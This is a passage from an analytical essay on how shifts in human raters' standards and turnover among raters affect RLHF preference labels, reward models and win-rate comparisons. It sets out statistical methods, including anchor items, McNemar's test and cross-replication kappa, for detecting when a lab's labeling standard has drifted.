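The labels have moved by more than three points, although nobody has changed their mind about bluntness.

### Observers who drift together

Carelessness lowers agreement, so a lab that tracks within-batch agreement has some chance of noticing it. A more troublesome pattern appeared in *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, a study in which observers worked in pairs under three feedback conditions. Some pairs learned how often they agreed with each other and with a reference coding, some learned only how often they agreed with each other, and the rest learned neither.

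The pairs with full feedback kept improving on both measures, and the pairs with no feedback got worse on both. The pairs who knew only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more with each other and less with the reference, apparently because each pair had settled on its own reading of the code. In all three groups, observers agreed more with their own partner than with members of other pairs.

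Many labeling projects may resemble the middle group. If a vendor rewards raters for agreeing with their colleagues, and nobody compares their labels with a fixed set of judgments, the raters have a reason to agree on a standard but no particular reason to agree on the original one.

In a 1970s master's thesis, *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wildman studied what happens when people train without an outside reference. Sixteen students, working in pairs, learned to record nine kinds of disruptive behavior in nursery-school children. One trainer taught four of the pairs and decided every question about the code. The other four pairs taught themselves while the trainer stayed in the room but refused to answer questions.

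Average agreement was 66% in both groups, but the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior on the same tapes. Two vendors could likewise report identical agreement while their labels follow different standards. Agreement was 70% within pairs and 62% between pairs. Agreement also rose from about 61% in the first two sessions to 69% in the last two.

Wildman also summarizes two findings from 1973 that make differences between raters harder to correct. O'Leary and Kent found that groups of observers could agree well internally and still differ from each other enough to distort an experiment's results. The differences were unstable, so the researchers could not fix them by adding or subtracting a constant for each group. If cohorts of raters behave the same way, a lab can't measure the gap between two vendors once and correct for it from then on. Romanczyk and colleagues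 found that observers adjusted how they interpreted some categories to match whoever was checking them. Raters who know which reviewer will see their labels could do the same, so replacing one reviewer might change a whole team's labels.

### Changes within a session and between days

Exam boards also need markers to apply the same standard from day to day. Congdon and McQueen (2000) found that individual markers of schoolchildren's writing became more severe or more lenient over a marking period of several days. This finding applies only partly to preference labels, because a rater who becomes stricter toward both answers may still choose the same one. The choice changes only if the rater becomes stricter about something that counts against one answer more than the other, such as a length of 250 words.

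A rater's accuracy can change sharply within a single session. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, truck and ship. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first hundred photographs with their accuracy on the second hundred. Average accuracy was about 95%, and 18 workers, or 0.7%, got worse by more than ten percentage points. One of them was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% for a short stretch and recovered. Other workers did well on the same photographs, so harder images don't explain the drops.

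Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, so a lab that relies on such checks would miss some people whose work gets worse. But 18 people out of 2,571 would barely change the labels from a large pool. The photographs also have correct answers, so these figures measure lapses of attention better than changes in standards.

Mou and colleagues also cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists, in which specificity, the share of healthy mammograms that the readers correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, a large change in a consistent direction. A similar daily pattern among preference raters would mostly cancel out when comparing March labels with September labels, unless the raters' working hours had changed. Longer-lasting causes are less likely to cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose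 that sustained stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, but have not yet tested the idea.

The clearest recent example of a shift without turnover comes from a study of writing style, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). Two experienced researchers read 1,000 sentences containing a particular contrastive phrase, all from papers on language technology, and marked the uses that annoyed them. They labeled the sentences in two batches on different days, in random order so that neither knew which papers were recent. Later they labeled a third set, which also included sentences by AI models. The table gives the share of uses in 2026 papers that each researcher found annoying.

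| | First batch | Second batch | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 11.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| Second reader | 5.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Average of the two | 8.6% | 10.8% | 11.5% |

The second reader's rate nearly doubled between the first two sets, then fell back. The first reader's rate held steady and then rose by about six points, which fits that reader's impression of becoming more sensitive to the phrase. With so few annoying sentences, each of these changes is only marginally larger than chance would produce, and the AI-written sentences in the third set may have affected how the readers judged the others. Between the second and third sets, the readers' rates moved in opposite directions, so their average changed by less than a point. A large team's average may be steadier than its members' individual rates because their changes partly cancel out, as long as those changes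 are independent.

In each batch, Zamaraeva and colleagues also showed each reader 40 of the early sentences a second time, without telling them. The first reader gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second to 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and the first reader's changes went both ways. But each repeat appeared in the same batch as its original, so the repeats could not show a change between batches. A lab that repeats items only within a week would likewise miss a standard that changes from month to month.

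These labels record personal reactions to single sentences, while contract raters compare whole answers under someone else's guidelines. People who apply precise definitions may drift much less. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found minimal variation over nine months of coding volleyball matches. But precise coding can drift too. The paper cites a study by Cobb and colleagues in which coding of athletes' behavior had drifted after one week and after four.

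### Separating veterans' drift from replacement

When a lab's labels change and its team has changed too, the lab can split the difference into two parts. Suppose stayers make a constant share $s$ of the labels. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the rates at which they choose the blunt answer in the first and second periods, $L_1$ the leavers' rate in the first period, and $N_2$ the newcomers' rate in the second. The change in the overall rate is then

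$$\Delta = s\,(S_2 - S_1) + (1-s)\,(N_2 - L_1)$$

The first term is the drift among raters who stay. The second is the effect of replacing those who leave with newcomers who judge differently. In the example below, raters who stay make 60% of the labels.

| | Share of labels | March | September | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60% | 70% | 67% | −1.8 points |
| Leavers, then newcomers | 40% | 70% | 55% | −6.0 points |
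| Whole team | 100% | 70% | 62.2% | −7.8 points |

Replacing raters accounts for more than three-quarters of the change. A lab that looked only at the overall rate might retrain everyone, even though most of the problem came from how it had trained the new raters.

The people who left would probably have drifted too, so we can't conclude that the rate would have been six points higher if nobody had left. If they had drifted as much as those who stayed, the rate without turnover would have been 67%, and turnover would have lowered it by 4.8 points.

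The formula also helps with the result from OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues named two causes of drift but tracked one overall rate, and two changes can cancel. If stayers who make 60% of the labels choose the baseline's summary four points more often than before, and newcomers choose it six points less often than the leavers did, the overall rate doesn't move at all:

$$0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 6 = 0$$

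There is no sign that this happened, but the overall rate could not have revealed it.

If the stayers' share of the labels changes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, the calculation needs another term:

$$\Delta = s_1(S_2 - S_1) + (1-s_1)(N_2 - L_1) + (s_2 - s_1)(S_2 - N_2)$$

Fast hiring can shift the labels even when nobody leaves. If the project in the example doubles in size and stayers make only 30% of the September labels, the extra term is $-0.3 \times 12$, or −3.6 points, and the total change becomes −11.4 points.

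The split is only as good as the comparison behind it. Stayers and newcomers have to judge similar pairs, and a project that gives newcomers the easy prompts would mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in standards. The numbers also have to be large enough. With 1,000 labels in each period, the 15-point gap between leavers and newcomers would stand out clearly, but the stayers' three-point change could easily be chance. (The uncertainty is greater still if a few busy raters make most of the labels.)

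Even a precise split does not show why the stayers changed. They might have drifted on their own, or they might have adjusted to the newcomers, particularly if their pay depends on agreeing with colleagues. If they adjusted to the newcomers, turnover caused both terms of the split. A lab could check when the stayers changed, since a change that began before the newcomers arrived can't have been a response to them.

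### How much would a stable team drift?

No published study has followed a team of preference raters with no turnover for long enough to measure how far their standards move, so any figure is a judgment based on related evidence. If reviewers keep comparing the team's labels with a fixed reference, a shift of a few points over a project seems a reasonable guess. OpenAI's check found no clear movement despite some hiring, but it might have missed a change that small. The average score given by the 63 researchers who rated the same idea twice did not shift significantly either.

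A stable team whose members get feedback only from one another could move further. The observers in pairs drifted away from the reference while agreeing more with each other, and nothing in that experiment suggests the drift would stop on its own. The drops in agreement of 16% and 25 points in the other observer studies are a poor guide to the size of the shift. Those studies measured agreement with a complicated code, and much of the loss apparently came from lack of care. A team can also lose that much agreement while its overall preference rate moves only a few points.

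Whether turnover adds more than this depends on how well newcomers learn the convention. In the cover letter example, suppose untrained people again choose the blunt answer 30% of the time, compared with the team's 70%, and newcomers take over 40% of the labels. If training moves newcomers 80% of the way to the team's standard, they choose the blunt answer 62% of the time. The overall rate then falls by 3.2 points, about as much as a well-supervised stable team might drift anyway. If training moves them only 20% of the way, they choose it 38% of the time and the overall rate falls by 12.8 points.

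## What does a changed standard do to the trained model?

The effect of a shift of a few points depends on how the lab uses its labels, and labs rarely throw old ones away. In OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. *Llama 2* describes weekly batches that added up to 1,418,091 comparisons, and Meta mixed in comparisons from public datasets. Meta's later projects also pooled old and new labels, as described earlier, so labels from March and September can end up in the same reward model.

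### The arithmetic of mixing

Suppose the old cohort chose the blunt answer to the cover letter 80% of the time and the new cohort chooses it 40% of the time. If a share $s$ of the labels is old, the reward model learns a rate of

$$p = 0.8s + 0.4(1-s)$$

An equal mix of old and new labels teaches the reward model 60%, a rate that matches neither cohort. If a quarter of the labels are old and three-quarters are new, it learns 50%. The two answers then get equal scores, so bluntness no longer affects the reward. The main model's tone will instead depend on its earlier training and on any other feature that happens to go with bluntness, such as formatting.

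Mixing old and new labels also makes the reward model less accurate. A model trained only on the old labels could match 80% of them by always picking the blunt answer, and one trained only on the new labels could match 60% of them by always picking the soft answer. A model trained on an equal mix picks the blunt answer, which matches 80% of the old labels but only 40% of the new ones.

A new standard affects the model slowly because old labels stay in the training data. Suppose a lab has four batches from the old cohort and adds new batches of the same size. The learned rate is 72% after one new batch, 60% after four, and 50% after twelve. This delay partly protects the model against drift, but it also slows the effect of guideline revisions that the lab wanted.

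Some labs use old labels at one stage of training but not another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained its reward model on all available labels but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the main model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. With an equal mix in the example above, the reward model would favor the blunt answer while DPO pushed the main model toward the soft one. In both stages, Meta kept only pairs where raters had marked the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", which probably removed many of the close calls that raters settle by convention.

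### How training enlarges a small shift

The last stage of training can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. In their paper on stressed raters, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard result for the ideal case, in which training finds the best balance between a high score and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$ and the blunt answer scores $\Delta r$ points more than the soft one, then

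$$\frac{P(\text{blunt})}{P(\text{soft})} = \frac{P_0(\text{blunt})}{P_0(\text{soft})} \times e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability. The table assumes that the starting model writes each answer half the time.

| Old labels | Rate learned | Score gap | Blunt answers if $\lambda = 1$ | Blunt answers if $\lambda = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.6% |
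| 75% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 84% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 16% |

With the weaker penalty, the difference between a model trained only on the old labels and one trained only on the new ones grows from 40 points to more than 80.

Even a very small shift could matter. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, raters' preference for one answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' scores. Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in their main runs. With that penalty, the shift would in the ideal case multiply the odds of the favored answer by 11, and the model would write it 92% of the time. Real training probably stops well short of the ideal, so this is not a forecast.

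OpenAI's summaries are a real example of enlargement. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The models that OpenAI trained with its reward models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger trained model's advantage over one that had only imitated human summaries. When the researchers optimized much harder against an earlier reward model, raters liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

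Meta had a similar problem with version 12 of its social chat model, which used too many emoji. Nie and colleagues report that a reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while another trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

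There is no sign that a changed labeling standard caused either problem. But training pushes the model toward whatever scores well, so it would probably amplify an error from a changed standard in the same way.

A reward model can also apply a convention beyond the cases where raters used it. For example, raters may choose the shorter answer only when two answers are equal on the facts. A reward model trained on many of these choices may score every short answer slightly higher, even when the answer leaves out something the user needed.

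### Do models learn their raters?

If reward models learned a standard that nearly everyone shares, it would hardly matter which cohort supplied the labels. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested a related question on three datasets for which crowd workers wrote questions or sentences. They trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, with and without a code identifying the worker who wrote each example. Adding the code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on the first dataset, from 53.6% to 55.3% on the second and from 82.9% to 84.5% on the third, though the second gain could be due to chance.

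They then tested the model on workers who had written none of its training examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on five groups of such workers than on random splits of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell for only about half the groups. For the most prolific workers in the two smaller datasets, moving 10–30% of a worker's examples into the training data raised accuracy on the rest by 10–20 points, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy on those examples. The largest dataset, with about 400,000 examples, showed little of this effect.

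These workers wrote text, which carries their habits of phrasing. A preference label reveals much less about the rater, because it records only a choice between two texts the rater didn't write.

The gap was smaller in the test by Ouyang and colleagues described earlier, where InstructGPT's reward models were 2.8 points less accurate for raters left out of the training data. OpenAI also hired other raters from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test, and they ranked the finished models much as the original team did. Neither test involved a later cohort.

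The 2.8-point gap could also come from a large disagreement about a few pairs. When one answer in a pair is blunt, a reward model that always picks it matches the old cohort's labels 80% of the time and the new cohort's 40%. If such pairs made up 7% of the total and the cohorts agreed about everything else, overall accuracy would differ by 0.07 × 40, or 2.8 points.

Meta's recent results across successive batches look much worse. The September 2024 reward model matched 60.8% of raters' choices in that month's live conversations but only 50–51% in the next three batches, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy on a batch rose sharply once Nie and colleagues added that batch to the training data. In fixed conversations, for example, the November model matched 61.9% of the December choices, while the December model matched 74.2%. They conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preference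 patterns. But as noted earlier, the answers also changed between batches and accuracy on old batches held up, so the raters may not have caused the drop.

A change in how raters work can affect a reward model even if the raters stay the same. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same people labeled three sets of pairs under different conditions. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of one another. Giving the raters guidelines and a description of what mattered in each pair improved the reward model by 1.1 points. The full procedure, which also let them use search engines and leading AI models, improved it by 3.2 points. These gains measure quality, so we can't infer from them how much a change in raters' taste would affect the model.

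*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that strong models trained on preference labels from weaker supervisors could do well on test pairs from the same dataset and still fail on other preference datasets. A lab that tests a reward model only on labels from its current raters could miss a similar failure on labels from later raters, though the other datasets in the study did not come from later cohorts of one team.

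Some of the more reassuring evidence comes from tasks with a clear goal. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run using either human or computer-generated labels, in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* The resulting behavior could be about equally good even when the two kinds of label did not agree closely. Many different sets of labels can teach a body to walk, because falling over is bad by almost any standard. Raters agree much less about how blunt an answer should be. A new cohort of raters is therefore unlikely to do much damage to a model's factual accuracy, but it could change the tone and length of answers more than a small fall in average accuracy suggests.

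### Why win rates from different periods can't be compared

Labs measure progress with win rates, which are how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's. Suppose version 4 of a model gives soft answers, version 5 gives blunt ones, and version 6 gives the same soft answers as version 4. The old cohort prefers version 5 to version 4 80% of the time, and the new cohort prefers version 6 to version 5 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied as if both cohorts had the same standard, multiplies the odds, $4 \times 1.5 = 6$, and predicts that version 6 beats version 4 in 86% of comparisons, but the correct figure is 50% because their answers are identical.

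Comparing two versions of a model with the same opponent solves only part of the problem. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on a model for businesses, compares both an earlier version and the final model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and finds substantial gains. Nie and colleagues report that raters preferred Meta's model to GPT-4o 37.4% of the time for version 3 and 46.2% for version 7. Such a comparison is sound if the same raters judge both versions during the same period. Otherwise, if the standard shifted toward softer answers, a blunt model's win rate against a softer opponent could fall from 80% to 40% without any change to either model.

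Meta used a better design for Llama 2. After training a new version, it had that version and the previous one write answers for the next round of labeling, so the same raters judged both. This shows which version the current raters prefer, but a lab still can't multiply the results from several rounds if the standard has moved. Trials that randomly assign users to the old or the new version don't need raters, although users' tastes can also change from one trial to the next.

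Scores from different reward models are also hard to compare. OpenAI adjusted each of its summarization reward models so that the human-written reference summaries scored zero on average. Two models adjusted this way share a zero point, but a blunt answer can still score above zero on one and below zero on the other.

### Changed raters or changed answers

A lab that sees a lower rate in September than in March usually has labels for only two of the four combinations it needs.

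| | March answers | September answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old cohort | 80% blunt | No labels |
| New cohort | No labels | 40% blunt |

The fall could come from the raters, the answers or both. The new cohort's ratings of common items, such as the anchor items described earlier, fill the lower left cell. If the cohort chooses the blunt answer 80% of the time on the March pairs, the standard has stayed the same and the answers have changed. If it does so 40% of the time, the raters account for the whole fall. At 60%, both have changed.

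A reward model's accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 matched raters' choices on 80.7% of pairs where they marked one answer as significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they marked it as negligibly better or were unsure. So a batch with more close pairs would lower the accuracy even if no rater's standard had changed.

### Ways to correct or combine old labels

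If only the answers have changed, the old labels need no correction because they are still right for the old answers. If the raters have changed, the lab has to decide which cohort's standard it wants before correcting any labels.

If it wants the new standard, it can have the current raters relabel old pairs. Suppose each pair takes 15 minutes, the time limit that one GlobalLogic rater had, and raters earn $15 an hour, the median in the union's survey. Relabeling all of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons would then cost about $5.3 million in wages. Relabeling 500 would cost about $1,900 and estimate the new preference rate to within about four points, assuming that the sample resembles the rest and the raters judge independently. Raters who share a vendor may not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if judgments within a group of 200 raters have a correlation of 0.1, the group provides only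 about as much information as ten independent raters. (Nobody has measured the real correlation.)

Another option is to give old labels less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each label's contribution to the training loss by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $t$ is the period when the rater made the label, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label loses half its weight in about 14 periods.

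Son and colleagues tested this on simulated drift over 100 periods. In one test, one reward model chose the preferred answers up to a certain period and another chose them afterward. When the switch came late and most labels had flipped, the weighted method was up to 20% more accurate than ordinary training. With fewer or no flipped labels, the two methods did about equally well. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The weighted method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training.

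The weighting reduces precision. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and equal batches, 100 periods of labels provide only about as much information as 39 fully weighted periods. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the total drift has a known limit and that every period has enough labels.

More importantly, Son and colleagues define success as matching the latest preferences. This is appropriate if users' tastes have changed or the lab has revised its guidelines. But if a new cohort of raters has drifted from a standard the lab wants to keep, down-weighting the old labels moves the model further from that standard. In the cover letter example, the model learns 60% from an equal mix of old and new labels, 48% if the old labels get a quarter of their normal weight, and 40% if they are dropped.

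Dropping old labels is simpler and may not lower accuracy much on average. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so halving the data should lower it by about that much. But the loss could be larger for rare kinds of prompts. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2's chat model only on answers from the second, and the new version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Bringing back the best answers from earlier versions fixed the problem. Meta had dropped sample answers, not preference labels, but a lab that discards its only labels on poetry may have the same problem.

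Adding a period term to the reward model lets a lab keep every label at full weight:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + b_t\,[f(A) - f(B)]\big)$$

Here $f$ measures a feature of the answer, such as bluntness (1 for blunt, 0 for soft), and $b_t$ is raters' extra preference for that feature in period $t$. The term has to depend on the answers, because a constant bonus for September would raise both scores equally and cancel out. In the example, if $b_t$ is 0 for March, it is −1.79 for September. Before training the main model, the lab sets $b_t$ to the value for the period whose standard it wants. The reward model can then still learn about facts and errors from the old labels without also learning the old preference for bluntness.

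This assumes that the lab has identified the feature that changed and has common items to estimate $b_t$. Otherwise the term could absorb a change in the answers, such as blunt answers that have become ruder. There is also little evidence that the method works in practice. Son and colleagues tried a crude version that added the period to each prompt, and it did no better than ignoring time. That may be because the model had to learn from the data how the period affected preferences, and the test period wasn't in that data.

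Labs can also stop a feature from influencing the reward model. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs by how much the two answers differed in length and emoji count. A strict filter would remove the cover letter pair, so the model wouldn't learn either cohort's taste for brevity from it. But the lab would then need another way to teach the model how long its answers should be.

If the lab knows which way its labels are biased, it can add new ones that counter the bias. Meta's reward model favored English replies to users who wrote in Hindi. Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons and added other training examples, and the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. If a lab's common items show a change only in pairs that differ in length, it could add new labels for those pairs and keep its old labels about facts.

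## How can a lab detect that the standard has moved?

A lab can tell whether its standard has moved only by collecting judgments of the same comparisons at different times. Agreement within a batch isn't enough, because a whole cohort of raters can shift in the same direction.

Agreement between raters can also stay similar when their labels change. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset, with two students on each pair. Each student judged the same pairs twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format they chose the better answer, and in the other they scored each answer from 1 to 5, which implies a choice. The two students on a pair made the same choice 59% of the time in the first format and 54% in the second, with kappas of 0.40 and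 0.38. But a student's own choices in the two formats matched on only 60% of pairs. Only about a quarter of the most disputed pairs in one format were also among the most disputed in the other.

Some of the mismatches are mild, because students could answer "no preference". If that answer counts as compatible with either choice, 88% of the choices match. Nobody repeated the same format, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the remaining mismatches. The study also compared formats, not cohorts. Still, a lab that saw only the two agreement figures would have had no reason to think the labels differed. The study's language models are a more extreme case. Pairs of small models agreed closely, with kappas of at least 0.75, but their labels matched the students' only moderately.

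### Repeating the same comparisons

Anchor items are the most direct check. The lab draws a random sample of pairs early in a project and stores both answers exactly as raters saw them. It mixes these pairs into every later batch, where they look like ordinary work. Several raters judge each pair in each batch, and the lab compares how often raters in each batch chose, for example, the blunter answer. OpenAI ran a similar check on its summarization raters, but the summaries changed whenever the baseline model did.

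A hidden repeat gives one rater the same pair twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose this as a way to measure how carefully people work. In their model, a rater pays full attention to a share $\eta$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. The chance that the rater's two labels match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ measures how unsettled the rater's choices are even with full attention. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a rater who is careful on 95% of pairs gives matching labels 93% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% does so 86% of the time. Telling these two raters apart reliably takes about 140 repeats. Checking labels against an expert's can take more. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels per rater, because so many of the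 pairs were close calls.

The lab has to space repeated items months apart if they are to measure drift as well as how careful raters are, and even then they cover only the raters who stay. Dropping every rater who fails the check can also change the labels, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with PluriHarms.

The third design has new raters judge old items. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US testing program that reports how schoolchildren's results change over time, calls this trend scoring. The National Center for Education Statistics, or NCES, which runs NAEP, lists 231 scorers and about 1.5 million written answers for the 2022 reading assessment alone. They have to apply the same standard as the scorers of earlier years. The procedure has four steps:

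1. Scorers train on one question at a time, using its scoring guide and examples of real answers.
2. The scoring system shows them a pool of answers from a previous assessment, which earlier scorers have already scored.
3. NCES compares the new scores with the old ones.
4. Separately, a second scorer rescores a sample of the current answers, about 1,000 out of 20,000 in large assessments and 500 out of 2,000 in smaller ones. This shows how far scorers in the same year agree.

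NCES then compares agreement across years with the agreement among scorers in the previous assessment. It wants the first to be within 8 percent of the second for questions with two or three score levels, and within 10 percent for questions with four to six. It also keeps a written scoring history for each question, which staff review before the next round.

To use trend scoring, a lab would have its September raters judge pairs from March and compare their choices with the stored labels. This doesn't require the original raters, so it still works after a lab loses a whole pool of them at once, as long as the lab kept the pairs and labels.

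If the lab knows in advance that a cohort is leaving, it can arrange an overlap, in which departing and incoming raters label the same pairs in the same weeks without seeing each other's choices. The interface, the guidelines and the model's answers are identical for everyone, so any consistent difference comes from the raters. The lab can also use current answers instead of old ones. But the departing raters may have drifted since March, and an overlap compares the newcomers only with their current judgments. Having both groups relabel some March pairs, and comparing the results with the original labels, would show whether both have moved.

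### Counting the flips

Suppose raters chose the blunt answer on 62% of 400 pairs in March and on 56% of 400 different pairs of the same kind in September. If all the judgments are independent, the size of the difference relative to chance variation is

$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.56}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.41 / 400}} \approx 1.7$$

where 0.59 is the average of the two rates. Chance alone pushes $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, and researchers usually treat that as the threshold. So a six-point fall in samples this small could easily be luck. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the lab would need about 1,050 judgments per batch.

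Much of the chance variation comes from differences between the pairs, so the lab can reduce it by having both cohorts judge the same 400 pairs. The rates in this table are again 62% and 56%.

| | September rater chose blunt | September rater chose soft |
|---|---|---|
| March rater chose blunt | 196 | 52 |
| March rater chose soft | 28 | 124 |

The 320 pairs on which the two raters agree say nothing about the direction of a shift. If the standard hasn't moved, the 80 flips should be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

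$$z = \frac{52 - 28}{\sqrt{52 + 28}} \approx 2.7$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If a fifth of pairs flip, as here, about 435 shared pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point shift. That takes 870 labels in total, compared with 2,100 for separate samples. For scores with more than two levels, the equivalent is the marginal homogeneity test, which Sgammato and Donoghue studied for exam scoring in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift* (2018).

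The test is only valid if the old labels didn't influence which pairs the lab chose. Testing programs often choose old answers by score. They take equal numbers from each score level, or choose half the answers that way and half in proportion to the original scores (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) calculated that selecting answers this way can make both the agreement rate and the usual test of average scores seriously misleading.

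Suppose 70% of March labels favor the blunt answer. Any two raters who share the March standard both choose blunt on 58% of pairs, both choose soft on 18%, and split on the other 24%. The lab picks 200 pairs labeled blunt in March and 200 labeled soft, and the September raters apply exactly the March standard. They choose blunt on 83% of the first group (58/70) and 40% of the second (12/30). The blunt rate appears to rise from 50% to 61%, with 80 flips toward blunt and 34 away from it, which gives a $z$ of 4.3. The standard hasn't changed, but some pairs were in the soft group because of one unusual judgment that the September raters didn't repeat.

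Weighting the two groups 70 to 30 brings the September rate back to 70%. Donoghue and colleagues found that this kind of correction fixes the expected values but doesn't guarantee that the usual margins of error hold. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023) showed that the selection does not affect one statistic, the odds ratio. In the example, it is 7.25 for both the whole dataset and the balanced sample. But the odds ratio measures how closely old and new labels are associated, so it can't show that raters have moved toward one kind of answer. The simplest solution is to choose pairs at random, or before anyone has labeled them. Anchors chosen because the original raters were unanimous have the same problem, since agreement on them will fall even if the standard hasn't changed.

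### Agreement between cohorts

A count of flips can miss a different kind of change. If 80 pairs flip toward blunt and another 80 flip toward soft, the overall rate stays the same, although the new cohort may be applying a different rule. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extend kappa to measure agreement between two groups of raters who judged the same items:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

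Here $d_o$ is how often a rater from one group disagrees with a rater from the other about the same item, and $d_e$ is how often they would disagree if the lab matched up labels from random items. For a choice between a blunt and a soft answer, let $a_i$ be the share of the first group's labels on pair $i$ that favor the blunt answer, $b_i$ the same share for the second group, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ the averages over all $n$ pairs. If every pair has the same number of labels from each group, then

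$$d_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[a_i(1-b_i) + b_i(1-a_i)\big] \qquad d_e = \bar a(1-\bar b) + \bar b(1-\bar a)$$

Raters who disagree a lot within their own group will also disagree with the other group. To allow for this, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within each group:

$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X \, \kappa_Y}}$$

A value near 1 means the second group's members can substitute for the first group's members about as well as the first group's members can substitute for one another. Measuring $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$ requires at least two labels per item from each group.

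Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur saw the same videos and used the same labeling template.

| Emotion | Cities compared | Kappa within each city | Kappa between them | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
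| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For awe, raters barely agreed with each other, even within a city, so the low agreement between the cities mostly reflects noise. For contentment, raters in each city agreed fairly well among themselves but no more than chance with raters in the other city. Two cohorts on one project, with the same guidelines, should differ much less than people on different continents. But a lab that moves its labeling to another country could get a result like this, and agreement within each batch wouldn't reveal it.

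Normalized $\kappa_x$ has the opposite weakness to the count of flips, because it can miss a shift that is the same size on every pair. In the table of 400 pairs, the kappa between the two cohorts is 0.59. If the shift toward soft answers were uniform, two March raters would agree on 81% of pairs (a kappa of 0.61), two September raters on 79% (0.58), and a March rater and a September rater on 80%. Normalized $\kappa_x$ would then be 0.99, almost a perfect match, and NAEP's 8 percent limit would not reveal the shift either. The statistic depends on whether the cohorts agree about which pairs favor bluntness most, and a uniform shift leaves that order unchanged. A lab therefore needs to check both the direction of the flips and the agreement between cohorts.

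### Estimating each rater's change

With enough anchor labels, a lab can estimate how much each rater has changed. Exam researchers use the many-facet Rasch model, which treats a score as the result of several separate influences:

$$\ln\frac{P_{k}}{P_{k-1}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - I_{jt} - F_k$$

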